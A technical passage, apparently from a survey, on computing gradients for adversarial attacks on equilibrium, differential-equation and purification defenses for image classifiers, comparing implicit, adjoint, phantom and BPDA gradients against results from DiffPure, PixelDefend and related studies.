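If the image x changes slightly, z⋆ has to change too, so that the equation still holds. Let S be the derivative of z⋆ with respect to the image, and let J and B be the step Jacobian and input Jacobian at z⋆. Differentiating both sides gives

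S = J · S + B, so S = (I − J)⁻¹ · B

This is the earlier recursion S(t+1) = J(t) · S(t) + B(t) once S has stopped changing. The attacker only needs the product of Sᵀ with g, the loss gradient at the final state, and can compute it in two steps:

u = Jᵀ · u + g

∇L(x) = Bᵀ · u

The first line is a linear system for one vector u, with as many entries as the state. The second line is a single multiplication. The result is usually called the implicit gradient, after the implicit function theorem.

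For the scalar loop z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + 0.1 x, J is 0.9 and B is 0.1, so the derivative of the fixed point with respect to x is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Backpropagation through 50 steps, starting from z = 0, gave 0.995 because the loop had not fully converged.

*Reviving and Improving Recurrent Back-Propagation* (Liao, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) gives two conditions for the formula: F must be continuously differentiable, and I − J must be invertible. A contracting loop always meets the second condition.

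The formula does not include the starting state. If the image only sets the starting state, B is zero and the implicit gradient is zero for every image, so the method is useful only for loops that re-inject the image.

Almeida and Pineda independently introduced this way of computing gradients in 1987, under the name recurrent backpropagation. Early applications included networks that store patterns and retrieve them from corrupted copies. Bai and colleagues used it in 2019 to train deep equilibrium models. In *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021), Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues differentiated with respect to the input and used the result to build adversarial examples. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) uses the derivative for a purpose other than attacks, to analyze how a denoiser's output depends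 on its input image.

### Solving the linear system

Inverting I − J directly is impractical. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, note that J can have more than a million rows and columns, and the cost of inversion grows with the cube of that number. The simplest alternative is a second fixed-point iteration, which starts from u(0) = 0:

u(k+1) = Jᵀ · u(k) + g

Each iteration multiplies a vector by Jᵀ, which is one backward pass through F. The program can record the activations of F once, at z⋆, and reuse them every time, so memory use doesn't grow with k. After k iterations,

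u(k) = (I + Jᵀ + (Jᵀ)² + … + (Jᵀ)^(k−1)) · g

This is the start of a Neumann series, the matrix version of a geometric series. After k terms, the missing part is (Jᵀ)^k · u, so if J multiplies the length of every vector by at most q < 1, the error is at most q^k times the length of u. In the scalar loop, one term gives a derivative of 0.1, ten terms give 0.65 and 44 terms give 0.99.

Ten terms give the same 0.65 that the last ten steps contributed to the full gradient. Liao and colleagues prove that whenever the last k states all equal z⋆, the k-term series equals backpropagation through the last k steps, because each of those steps has the same Jacobian. Unlike the series, backpropagation needs memory proportional to k.

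When a loop has settled, the implicit and full gradients agree closely. Geng and colleagues checked this on a small network with a contraction factor of 0.9. They ran 100 forward steps, then computed the gradient in two ways, by backpropagating through all the steps and by solving the linear system. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was above 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction.

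The backward iteration can diverge even when the implicit gradient exists. The earlier network z = max(0, −3z + x) has J = −3 at its equilibrium for x = 4. The equation u = −3u + 1 has the solution 1/4, which is the correct sensitivity, but iterating it from 0 diverges, giving 1, −2, 7, −20. As in the forward loop, moving only a quarter of the way to the new value at each step fixes this.

Other solvers can handle such cases. Equilibrium models often use Broyden's method for the backward system as well as the forward one. Liao and colleagues also tried conjugate gradients, a standard method for symmetric matrices. Since J usually isn't symmetric, they had to apply the method to a modified system, which can slow convergence.

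A PGD attack on an equilibrium model normally needs a forward solve and a backward solve at every attack step. Gurumurthy and colleagues instead update z, u and the image in a single loop, which made adversarial training about three times faster. Until the loop converges, it updates the image using a gradient computed from a state that has not converged. Yang and colleagues, whose attacks on equilibrium models appear below, point out that coupling the three updates also makes convergence harder.

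### Cheaper gradients made for training

Training an equilibrium model requires a backward solve for every batch, so researchers have looked for approximations that need less computation. *JFB* (2021) introduced Jacobian-free backpropagation, which replaces the inverse of I − J with the identity matrix. This keeps only the first term of the Neumann series, so u = g, as *On the Convergence of Jacobian-Free Backpropagation for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) explains. In practice, the program runs the loop without recording activations, then applies F once more with recording on and backpropagates through that step.

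*Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses a stochastic version that backpropagates through a random number of final steps. This takes slightly more computation than the one-step version but much less than a full backward solve.

Geng and colleagues propose phantom gradients, which use a few damped steps. Starting from the solver's output, the unrolled version runs k steps of

z ← (1 − λ) · z + λ · F(z, x)

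and backpropagates through them, treating the solver's output as a constant. The damping factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and a typical setting is k = 5 with λ = 0.5. A second version uses k terms of a damped Neumann series at z⋆. On ImageNet, the unrolled version made training 1.7 times faster and the backward pass alone 12 times faster. Accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.3% for the implicit gradient.

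A gradient that trains a model well can still be a poor guide for an attack. Suppose the state has two entries and the image has one pixel x:

- z₁ ← 0.9 z₁ + 0.1 x, which settles slowly at x
- z₂ ← 0.5 x, which settles immediately

If the loss is z₁ − z₂, its true derivative at equilibrium is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the attacker should raise the pixel. The one-term gradient is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so PGD lowers the pixel instead. The Neumann series has the wrong sign until its seventh term. The phantom gradient with k = 5 and λ = 0.5 also has the wrong sign, at about −0.26.

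Geng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a phantom gradient points within 90 degrees of the implicit gradient, so a small enough step along it raises the loss. But the guarantee can only hold if there are at least as many variables being changed as entries in the state. Model weights are often numerous enough, but an image usually has too few pixels because the state has many channels, so an attacker can't rely on the guarantee. The example above meets the stated bound with one term but has only one pixel for two state entries, and the gradient points the wrong way.

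### When the loop hasn't converged

The implicit gradient assumes that z⋆ = F(z⋆, x). If the solver stops before reaching a fixed point, the attacker differentiates an equation that doesn't hold.

The loop z(t+1) = x − 1.1 z(t), starting from 0, has a fixed point at x/2.1, so the implicit gradient is 1/2.1, or about 0.48. But each step moves the state further from that point. After eight steps the state is about −0.54x, so its derivative is about −0.54 and the implicit gradient has the wrong sign. Solving the backward system more accurately wouldn't help, because 1/2.1 is already the exact solution.

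The usual test of convergence is the relative residual:

‖F(z, x) − z‖ / ‖F(z, x)‖

The residual is zero at a fixed point. In the example it is about 1.3 after eight steps, so the state is still changing by more than its own size. A small residual doesn't always mean the state is close to the fixed point. In a loop with contraction factor q, the state's distance from the fixed point can be as large as ‖F(z, x) − z‖ / (1 − q), which is ten times the last change when q is 0.9.

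Papers also differ in which gradient they call exact. Geng and colleagues use the word for the implicit gradient. McCallum and colleagues treat the finite computation as the model, so their exact gradient is the one through the steps that were run, and the implicit gradient is an approximation. The second usage fits attacks better, because an adversarial image has to fool the classifier that actually runs.

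### An adversarially trained model with no equilibrium

Yang and colleagues found a severe case of this problem on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained an equilibrium model of about 10 million parameters, using the implicit gradient both to create the adversarial images and to update the weights. The solver, Broyden's method, ran for eight iterations in the forward pass and seven in the backward pass. After training, the relative residual was above 0.75 at every iteration, so the solver could not find an equilibrium in the steps allowed.

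They attacked this model at 8/255 with three methods: PGD with the implicit gradient, PGD with the unrolled phantom gradient, and Square Attack, which uses no gradient:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, implicit gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD, implicit gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
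| Square Attack | 5.95% |

The model was barely robust to Square Attack, but the implicit-gradient attack made it slightly more accurate, and running that attack for a hundred times more steps didn't make it more effective. Someone who tested only with the implicit-gradient attack would have concluded that adversarial perturbations had no effect.

The unrolled gradient worked much better but still left accuracy 31 points higher than Square Attack did. It differentiates through a few steps taken after the solver's output and omits how the image influenced that output. None of the attacks backpropagated through Broyden's own updates, although storing eight iterations would have been feasible. The gradient through those updates might have reduced accuracy further.

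Yang and colleagues then trained models with more solver iterations:

| Solver iterations (forward/backward) | Clean accuracy | PGD, implicit gradient | PGD, unrolled gradient | Training speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 28.3 |
| 18/20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 22.3 |
| 30/30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | 7.6 |
| 50/50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | 5.3 |

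With 18 or more forward iterations, the gap between the two gradients shrank from 43 points to less than five. Square Attack, which left the 18/20 model at 47.20%, was now weaker than both gradient attacks, as expected when the gradients work. Each row is a separately trained model, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the first model ran for more iterations at test time.

A stronger penalty on the Jacobian during training didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.4 to as much as 3.2 while keeping eight forward iterations, and every residual stayed above 0.6. In the model with the strongest penalty, the magnitude of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue rose far above 1 during training.

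Training with the unrolled phantom gradient did fix convergence, reducing the residual to 0.04 with the same eight forward and seven backward iterations. But the implicit gradient still produced weaker attacks on this model. PGD left 48.03% robust accuracy with the implicit gradient and 42.67% with the unrolled gradient, while Square Attack left 45.34%. PGD had only ten steps, so the comparison with Square Attack isn't entirely fair. Even so, a small residual doesn't guarantee that the implicit gradient gives the best attack.

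This is more likely due to how the model computes its output than to an inaccurate backward solve. After the solver stops, the model takes the same kind of damped steps that the unrolled gradient differentiates, so that gradient is exact for the last part of the computation. Inaccuracy in the backward solve explains little, since robust accuracy fell by only about one point when Yang and colleagues raised the attack's backward iterations to as many as 20.

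### Comparison with ordinary networks

Yang and colleagues also compared equilibrium models with ordinary adversarially trained networks of the same size. They reported each equilibrium model's results with an added defense that averages the states from all solver iterations. The table also includes the original output, which uses only the final state, and gives the lowest accuracy under each type of attack:

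| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium model, averaged states | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| Equilibrium model, final state | 10 million | 78.03% | 42.67% | 37.27% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium model, averaged states | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |
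| Equilibrium model, final state | 48 million | 82.92% | 48.58% | 43.97% |

Yang and colleagues described the averaged models as competitive with ordinary networks or slightly more robust. But judged by the lowest figure in each row, the averaged models are 1.4 and 0.5 points less robust than ordinary networks, and the models that use only the final state are 8 to 11 points less robust. The averaged models' figures may still be too high, because ten-step PGD was more effective than AutoAttack against both, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. The researchers suggest that AutoAttack fits its images too closely to inaccurate gradients.

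The training methods may account for some of the difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, report that weight decay, which is standard in adversarial training for ordinary networks, made the loss invalid after about 20 passes through the data. They changed the training and added updates to the input image during the forward solve. The resulting model scored 51.50%, compared with 49.14% for ResNet-18 under the same adversarial training method. Their tests included 144 versions of the unrolled attack, many starting from states before convergence. However, according to the published formula, none of these versions computes gradients through the updates to the input image, so a stronger attack may exist.

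In the related work section of their 2026 paper, Sato and Iiduka still cite Yang, Pang and Liu's original study as the study on how to attack these models correctly. The other 2026 papers discussed here use implicit gradients and their approximations for training and analysis, so they don't update that study's robustness figures.

### Networks trained by equilibrium propagation

Some recurrent classifiers settle at an equilibrium because their updates follow an energy function Φ. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer et al., 2024) tests a version in which each new state is the derivative of Φ with respect to the old one. The image stays fixed as the lowest layer, so it enters every update.

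Equilibrium propagation trains such a network without backpropagating through the loop. The network first settles without the label. Training then adds a small multiple β of the loss to the energy, lets the network settle again, and repeats this with −β. The difference between the two new equilibria, divided by 2β, gives the gradient for the weights.

For the attacks, Mansingh and colleagues instead backpropagated from the prediction to the pixels through the settling phase, using 10 to 70 steps. This gives the full gradient for a loop of that length, without assuming convergence.

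An attacker could also adapt the training method to compute the implicit gradient for the image. The Jacobian of these updates is the matrix of second derivatives of Φ, which is symmetric, so the shift in the equilibrium as β approaches zero is proportional to the vector u in the implicit formula. Comparing the derivative of Φ with respect to the pixels at the two equilibria then gives the implicit gradient, which would be a useful check on the unrolled gradient.

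They concluded that the networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, don't support this:

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 6% |
| Ordinary training | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% |
| Adversarial training (strongest version) | 56% | 57% | 51% | 26% |

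Equilibrium propagation helped against small perturbations, but at 8/255 the network was no more robust than an ordinary one. The CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack are unreliable because the row for equilibrium propagation repeats every number from the PGD test with limits on Euclidean distance, probably due to a copying error.

The gradients seem to have worked. Mansingh and colleagues found that attacks through more steps of the loop were stronger, with the improvement leveling off at 60 to 70 steps. Vanishing gradients would have made the longer attacks weaker. They also cite the agreement between AutoAttack and PGD as evidence, but this check isn't independent because AutoAttack includes gradient attacks. Square Attack alone is a better comparison. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 was 24% under Square Attack and 6% under the whole of AutoAttack, so the gradient attacks found adversarial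 examples that Square Attack missed.

*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) tests another network that settles toward low energy, but doesn't compute gradients through the settling process. It computes adversarial images on an ordinary feedforward network trained on MNIST and then passes them to the predictive-coding network. The paper acknowledges that an image pushed into another attractor's basin would fool both networks. An attack using gradients through the settling process would search for such images, so the results don't show how the network would perform against a white-box attacker.

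## Adjoint gradients for continuous-time defenses

Some defenses follow a differential equation, which a computer can only solve approximately, step by step. The adjoint method computes the gradient from the equation and needs very little memory. But an adversarial image has to fool the program that approximates the equation, and that program's gradient can differ.

### From a loop to an equation

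Let the state z(t) change continuously as time t runs from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = f(z, t)

Here f is a neural network, and the starting state z(0) is the image or a set of features computed from it. Some defenses also add noise throughout, which adds a term to the Euler step from the first section:

z(t+h) = z(t) + h · f(z(t), t) + √h · c(t) · (fresh Gaussian noise)

where h is the length of a time step and c(t) sets the strength of the noise.

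DiffPure, a noisy defense by Nie and colleagues, adds noise up to time 0.1 of a diffusion model's noising process, then solves the denoising equation back to time 0 in 100 steps of 0.001. In a deterministic version, the denoising equation adds no fresh noise and has half the pull toward more probable images, but the defense still adds random noise at the start.

### The adjoint equation

Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to z(t), and let A(t) be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. One Euler step has the Jacobian I + h · A(t), so backpropagation gives

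a(t) = a(t+h) + h · A(t)ᵀ · a(t+h)

Moving a(t+h) to the left, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero turns this into a differential equation:

da/dt = −A(t)ᵀ · a(t), with a(1) = g

This is the adjoint equation. Solving it from t = 1 back to t = 0 gives a(0), which is the gradient with respect to the image if the image is the starting state. If f also uses the image directly, the attacker adds the integral of (∂f/∂x)ᵀ · a(t) over time, which replaces the earlier sum of B(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) terms. Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) derive the same equation in *ANODE* by treating the forward differential equation as a constraint and a(t) as its Lagrange multiplier.

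The matrix A(t) depends on the state at time t. To avoid storing the states, the usual method solves for them again in reverse:

1. Solve the defense's equation forward and keep only the final state z(1).
2. Compute g, the loss gradient at z(1).
3. Solve the equations for z and a together, from t = 1 back to t = 0.

At each backward step, the program evaluates f once, backpropagates through it once and discards the activations, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. For a noisy defense, the program also replays the original noise in reverse, but the noise adds no term to the equation for a.

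*On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) points out that prominent papers have used "adjoint method" both for differentiating the equation and then discretizing the result, and for discretizing first and then differentiating. Discretizing first is ordinary backpropagation through the solver's steps. Here, "adjoint" means differentiating first.

### One equation, two gradients

In a simple example, the state follows dz/dt = −z³ from t = 0 to t = 1, starting from a one-pixel image with value x = 0.8. The loss is the final state, whose exact solution is z(1) = x/√(1 + 2x²). Its derivative with respect to x is 0.290 at x = 0.8.

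Suppose the defense solves this equation with a single Euler step of length 1. The program then computes x − x³ = 0.288. The derivative is 1 − 3x² = −0.92, so a small increase in the pixel value lowers the output.

The adjoint method also takes one Euler step, but it starts from the final state, so it evaluates the derivative of f at 0.288 instead of 0.8 and gets a gradient of 1 − 3 × 0.288² = 0.75. The equation's true gradient is also positive, but the program's is negative, so PGD would move the pixel the wrong way.

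Shorter steps bring the two gradients together:

| Euler steps | Gradient of the program | Adjoint gradient | Starting state recovered in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.287 | 0.293 | 0.794 |

*A Memory-Efficient Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Framework Based on High-Level Adjoint Differentiation* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) bounds this mismatch for Euler's method. Even with the correct states, the adjoint solver evaluates the derivatives of f at the state after each step, while backpropagation evaluates them at the state before it. The resulting error per step is at most h² times a term containing the second derivatives of f. Since the number of steps is proportional to 1/h, the total error is roughly proportional to h. In the table, going from 10 to 100 steps shrinks the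 gap about tenfold.

Gholami and colleagues also find an error proportional to the step length. They then warn that the error can become large for small steps, although their formula implies that it shrinks as the steps get smaller.

### Recovering the states in reverse

The last column of the table shows a second source of error. Solving the equation backwards should return the state to 0.8, but with one step it gives 0.31. The adjoint then uses derivatives at states that the defense never produced.

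This problem is worst for equations that contract because, as with the reversible loops discussed earlier, going backwards expands every error. Gholami and colleagues use the example dz/dt = −100z, which is easy to solve forwards. Solving it forwards and then backwards over one unit of time takes about 200,000 steps to get within 1% of the starting value. If the constant is −10,000, the starting value cannot be recovered in 64-bit arithmetic. They also passed a handwritten digit through a single convolutional block and tried to recover it by solving backwards. The result looked nothing like the digit, even with a solver that adjusts its own step length.

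*Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) reports similar failures for a convolutional network and for the van der Pol equation, a standard oscillator model. It addresses them by storing the forward states.

Storing the states from the forward pass works because only recovering them backwards in time is unstable. The attacker also solves the equation for a(t) backwards, but a(t) contracts in that direction if the state contracts going forwards.

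The adjoint method is therefore poorly suited to defenses that work by contraction, such as SODEF and many purifiers. The more effectively such a defense removes differences between inputs, the harder it is to recover its earlier states.

### Solvers that choose their own steps

Many solvers vary their step length. A common one, Dopri5, computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of each new state and treats the difference as the error. If the error exceeds a tolerance, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it accepts the step and uses the error to choose the next step's length.

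The step lengths therefore depend on the image, and a small perturbation can change them or even the number of steps. The adjoint solver also chooses its own steps during the backward pass. *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020) warns that the gradient may be inaccurate if these differ from the forward steps and the tolerances aren't small enough.

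Huang and colleagues attributed the apparent robustness of their own stabilized networks to adaptive solvers. With fixed-step solvers, these networks scored 0% under PGD. With Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, a network of the same design scored 71.20% under 20 steps of PGD and 63.20% under 1,000. A neural differential equation without the stabilizing design scored 0% with fixed-step solvers and 42.69% with Dopri5 in the 20-step test.

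Two other attacks then broke the stabilized networks. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses gradients with a margin loss, and SPSA estimates the gradient from loss values at randomly perturbed images. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of about 8/255, for a network with one stabilized block and for an ordinary network with adversarial training:

| Attack | Stabilized block, ordinary training | Ordinary network, adversarial training |
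|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| SPSA | 11.68% | 65.97% |
| CW | 0% | 39.77% |

The PGD results were misleading, since the network that looked more robust under PGD failed completely under CW. The cause is less certain. Huang and colleagues argue that changes in step length distort the gradient, and show that step lengths do change during an attack. At a tolerance of 0.1, the end of the first step moved from time 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 attack iterations. At a tolerance of 0.001, it moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, although the solver went from three steps to four.

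If these shifts were the main cause, the tighter tolerance should have removed most of the apparent robustness, but the stabilized network still scored 63.87% under 20 steps of PGD. The CW attack's 100% success rate is also hard to explain this way, because the attack needs gradients through the same kind of solver.

The loss function may matter more. PGD used cross-entropy, which can saturate, while CW and SPSA used margin losses, which are based on differences between class scores. The solver still seems to matter, because PGD with cross-entropy broke the fixed-step networks. However, each solver had its own trained network, and training with an adaptive solver may have produced more extreme scores. Running PGD with a margin loss on the same networks would help separate the two explanations.

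### The evidence from DiffPure

DiffPure's published robust accuracy depended on gradients computed with the adjoint method. Nie and colleagues used these gradients to run AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy, 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data.

They made three checks on the gradient, none of which could settle whether it was good enough:

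- They compared the adjoint with a known derivative for data that follow a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the error shrank as the steps got shorter. In this case f is linear in the state, so its derivative is the same at every state. Errors in the recovered state can't affect the gradient, as they can in a neural network.
- Reducing the step length from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed robust accuracy. This would happen if the gradient were accurate, but also if the attack were failing at both step lengths.
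- The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 85.42%, so the adjoint attack was stronger. This shows that the gradient carried some information, but a better gradient could still do much more damage.

Lee and Kim (2023) ran the most direct test of the adjoint gradient in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They attacked the deterministic version of DiffPure using ten denoising steps of size 0.01, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the full gradient. The defense, budget and type of attack were the same, so the 34.5-point gap is strong evidence that the adjoint gradient weakened the attack.

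For the original, noisy DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 74.38% robust accuracy when they attacked it with adjoint gradients. They couldn't fit the full gradient in memory, so they also attacked it with gradients computed through a purifier with fewer steps, which was far more effective than using the adjoint.

Du and colleagues re-ran the adjoint attack on the noisy version in 2026, and it hardly worked. Robust accuracy was 91.67% when they scored each finished image over 50 purifications, compared with 93.33% on clean images. They report a sample of 100 images, but 91.67% is not a possible share of 100. It matches 55 out of 60. If that was the sample, the attack reduced the number of correctly classified images by one, and the margin of error is about 7 points. Even so, the result is far above the 41.76% they measured with PGD and full gradients on 510 images.

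| Defense and evaluation | Adjoint | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic DiffPure, Lee and Kim | 70.47% | 35.96% |
| DiffPure, one purification per image, Du and colleagues | 88.33% | 43.53% |
| DiffPure, 50 purifications per image, Du and colleagues | 91.67% | 41.76% |
| SODEF, Lee and Kim | 57.76% | 49.28% |

The adjoint figure for SODEF matches the originally published one. The full-gradient figure is below the 53.69% that Lee and Kim list for the classifier without the differential equation. By this measure, adding the equation made the classifier slightly easier to attack, which agrees with the result of the earlier transfer attack.

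The adjoint results for the noisy DiffPure range from 70.64% to 91.67%, a wider spread than sampling error can explain. Some of the drop to 70.64% may come from counting unlucky purifications as successful attacks. Du and colleagues warn that counting an image as broken the first time a random purification fails overstates the attack's success, and they re-test the saved images after the attack ends.

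Nie and colleagues reported 39.86% robust accuracy for the deterministic version and took this as evidence that the fresh noise protects the defense. They said the adjoint could also be used for this version, but their figure is about 31 points below Lee and Kim's adjoint result and close to the full-gradient one. Their usual steps were a tenth as long as Lee and Kim's, which should make the adjoint more accurate. They also reported the lower of the scores from two versions of AutoAttack, one of which includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so some of the successful attacks may not have used the adjoint.

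By 2024, researchers had largely rejected the adjoint method for attacking purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) describes it as a flawed attack, citing two earlier papers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients instead.

### When the adjoint is accurate enough

The adjoint gives nearly the same gradient as differentiating the program when each step changes the state and the derivatives of f very little, and when the backward solve recovers the forward states. A short time step alone doesn't guarantee this. For dz/dt = −100z, an explicit Euler step of 0.01 takes the state to zero. In a diffusion purifier, the pull toward realistic images can change sharply when little noise remains, so even a step of 0.001 may be too long near the end.

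The adjoint is exact for any step size if f is linear in the state and doesn't change over time, and both solves use Euler's method with the same fixed steps. Every step then has the same Jacobian, so the gradient is correct even if the recovered states are wrong. Neural networks aren't linear, so this case is mainly useful for testing code.

An attacker can compare the starting state recovered by the backward solve with the true one, which takes almost no extra computation. A large difference means the gradient is unreliable, but the gradient can also be wrong when the difference is small, because the adjoint can still use derivatives from the wrong end of each step. The attacker can therefore also compare the signs of the adjoint and full gradients on a few images, since PGD uses the signs.

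An attacker who can compute the full gradient, though, has little reason to use the adjoint. Storing all 100 states of DiffPure takes about 1.2 MB for a CIFAR-10 image, so the adjoint saves almost no memory compared with checkpointing. The adjoint was also slower in the test by Du and colleagues, taking 23 minutes per image compared with 18 for the full gradient.

Zhang and Zhao provide software that discretizes first, stores selected states and applies the matching derivative formula to each step. It also handles implicit solvers, where each new state is the solution of an equation. For these, it solves one linear system per step in the backward pass instead of differentiating the solver's internal iterations. On image classification, the software was up to twice as fast as the original adjoint method.

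With an adaptive solver, the attacker can record the accepted steps and backpropagate through them. This removes the mismatch between forward and backward steps but treats the step lengths as constants, even though changing the image can change them. The attacker therefore still has to test each finished adversarial image on the real defense, with the step lengths recomputed for that image.

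## Replacing the backward pass with a simpler function

An attacker who can't differentiate a loop, or lacks the resources to, can treat it as a simpler function during the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), for defenses whose derivatives are missing or useless. According to Lee and Kim, most designers of purifiers came to regard it as the strongest white-box attack available, because it doesn't need the defense's own gradient.

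### The real defense forwards, an approximation backwards

Let P(x) be the image that a purifier returns for the input x, and let H be a differentiable function that resembles P. One attack step works as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image to get P(x).
2. Run the classifier on P(x) and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to P(x).
3. Multiply g by the transpose of H's Jacobian, in place of P's.
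4. Use the result as the gradient in the PGD update.

The usual choice for H is the identity, H(x) = x. Step 3 then changes nothing, and the attacker applies the classifier's gradient at the purified image directly to the input image. Researchers had already used this substitution, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks containing units without derivatives.

The identity also saves time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) cites these savings as the reason for using BPDA on diffusion purifiers.

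The forward pass must still run the actual purifier. If the attacker replaces the purifier with the identity function in both passes, the attack targets the undefended classifier, and the loss no longer reflects whether the purifier has undone the latest change. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, the purifier that searches for a more probable image nearby. When the forward pass runs the purifier, the approximation can still make the direction of a step wrong, but the loss is computed on the defended classifier.

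### The error of the identity

The full gradient through a loop is S(T)ᵀ · g, where S(T) is the derivative of the final state with respect to the image. If K is the Jacobian of H, BPDA returns Kᵀ · g, so its error is

(K − S(T))ᵀ · g

For a purifier that uses the image only as its starting state, S(T) is the product of the step Jacobians. With the identity as H, the gap between the two Jacobians is

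J(T−1) ⋯ J(0) − I = Σ J(T−1) ⋯ J(t+1) · (J(t) − I), summed over t = 0, …, T−1

Every step that differs from the identity adds an error, which later steps transform. If no J(t) differs from the identity by more than δ, the total error is at most (1 + δ)^T − 1. For δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.1 after 10 steps and 1.7 after 100.

A purified image looks much like the original, but the purifier's derivative can still be far from the identity. For example, a perfect purifier would return the same clean image for every input within the attack budget. Its output would never differ from its input by more than the budget, yet its derivative would be zero.

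A two-pixel purifier shows how the identity goes wrong as a loop gets longer. At each step, both pixels move a tenth of the way toward their average, so the average stays the same and the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.9. Let the loss be the first purified pixel minus half the second. The identity always gives the gradient (1, −0.5), while the exact gradient changes with T:

| Steps T | Exact gradient for x₁ | Exact gradient for x₂ |
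|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | −0.425 |
| 10 | 0.512 | −0.012 |
| 11 | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.254 | 0.246 |

With up to 10 purifier steps, the identity approximation gives a gradient with the right sign for both pixels, so PGD takes the same step as with the exact gradient. From 11 purifier steps on, the approximate gradient has the wrong sign for x₂. At T = 50, PGD with BPDA raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount, and the purifier cancels almost all of the change. The loss increases by 1.5% of the increase the attacker could achieve by raising both pixels.

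### Why an inexact direction can still work

A step raises the loss, to first order, if it has a positive inner product with the true gradient. A step that uses only the signs of an approximate gradient meets this condition if those signs are right more often than wrong, with each pixel weighted by the absolute value of its true gradient.

Suppose all pixels matter equally and the approximation gets 55% of the gradient signs right. If the same 45% are wrong at every step, those pixels end up at the wrong edge of the budget, and the attack achieves only 10% of the possible first-order gain. If different pixels are wrong at each step, the errors partly cancel. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, each pixel follows a random walk biased in the right direction, and the average gain after 100 steps is about 32%. Smaller steps and a longer attack raise it further. Athalye and colleagues likewise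 found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an exact gradient, because each step is slightly off.

Extra iterations can't correct an error that repeats, as in the two-pixel purifier.

The identity can also be more useful than the exact gradient. In the earlier two-basin loop, the exact gradient after 200 steps was about 10⁻¹⁵, which rounds to zero in half precision. The identity's derivative is 1, which has the correct sign, and using it lets PGD cross into the other basin. Athalye and colleagues note that attackers can use BPDA on differentiable networks to get a more useful gradient.

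### PixelDefend

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a generative network that predicts an image's color values one at a time. For each value, the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The defense greedily replaces each value with the most probable level within a fixed distance of the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, this loop takes 3,072 steps.

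The output changes only in whole levels, so its exact derivative is zero or undefined. Backpropagating through every step wouldn't have helped, even with unlimited memory.

The attack mentioned earlier, which reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%, used BPDA with a budget of about 8/255. The classifier scored 95% on clean images. Athalye and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier and found that PixelDefend added no robustness. Their version of PixelDefend used a newer generative network, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available, but the change of network is unlikely to explain a 37-point drop.

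The identity may suit PixelDefend because the defense limits how far each pixel can move from its input value. When the level the network rates most likely is outside the allowed range, the best level within the range is often its edge, which moves one for one with the input. The attack also succeeds even though PixelDefend's loop is long, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether BPDA works.

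### Closed-loop control

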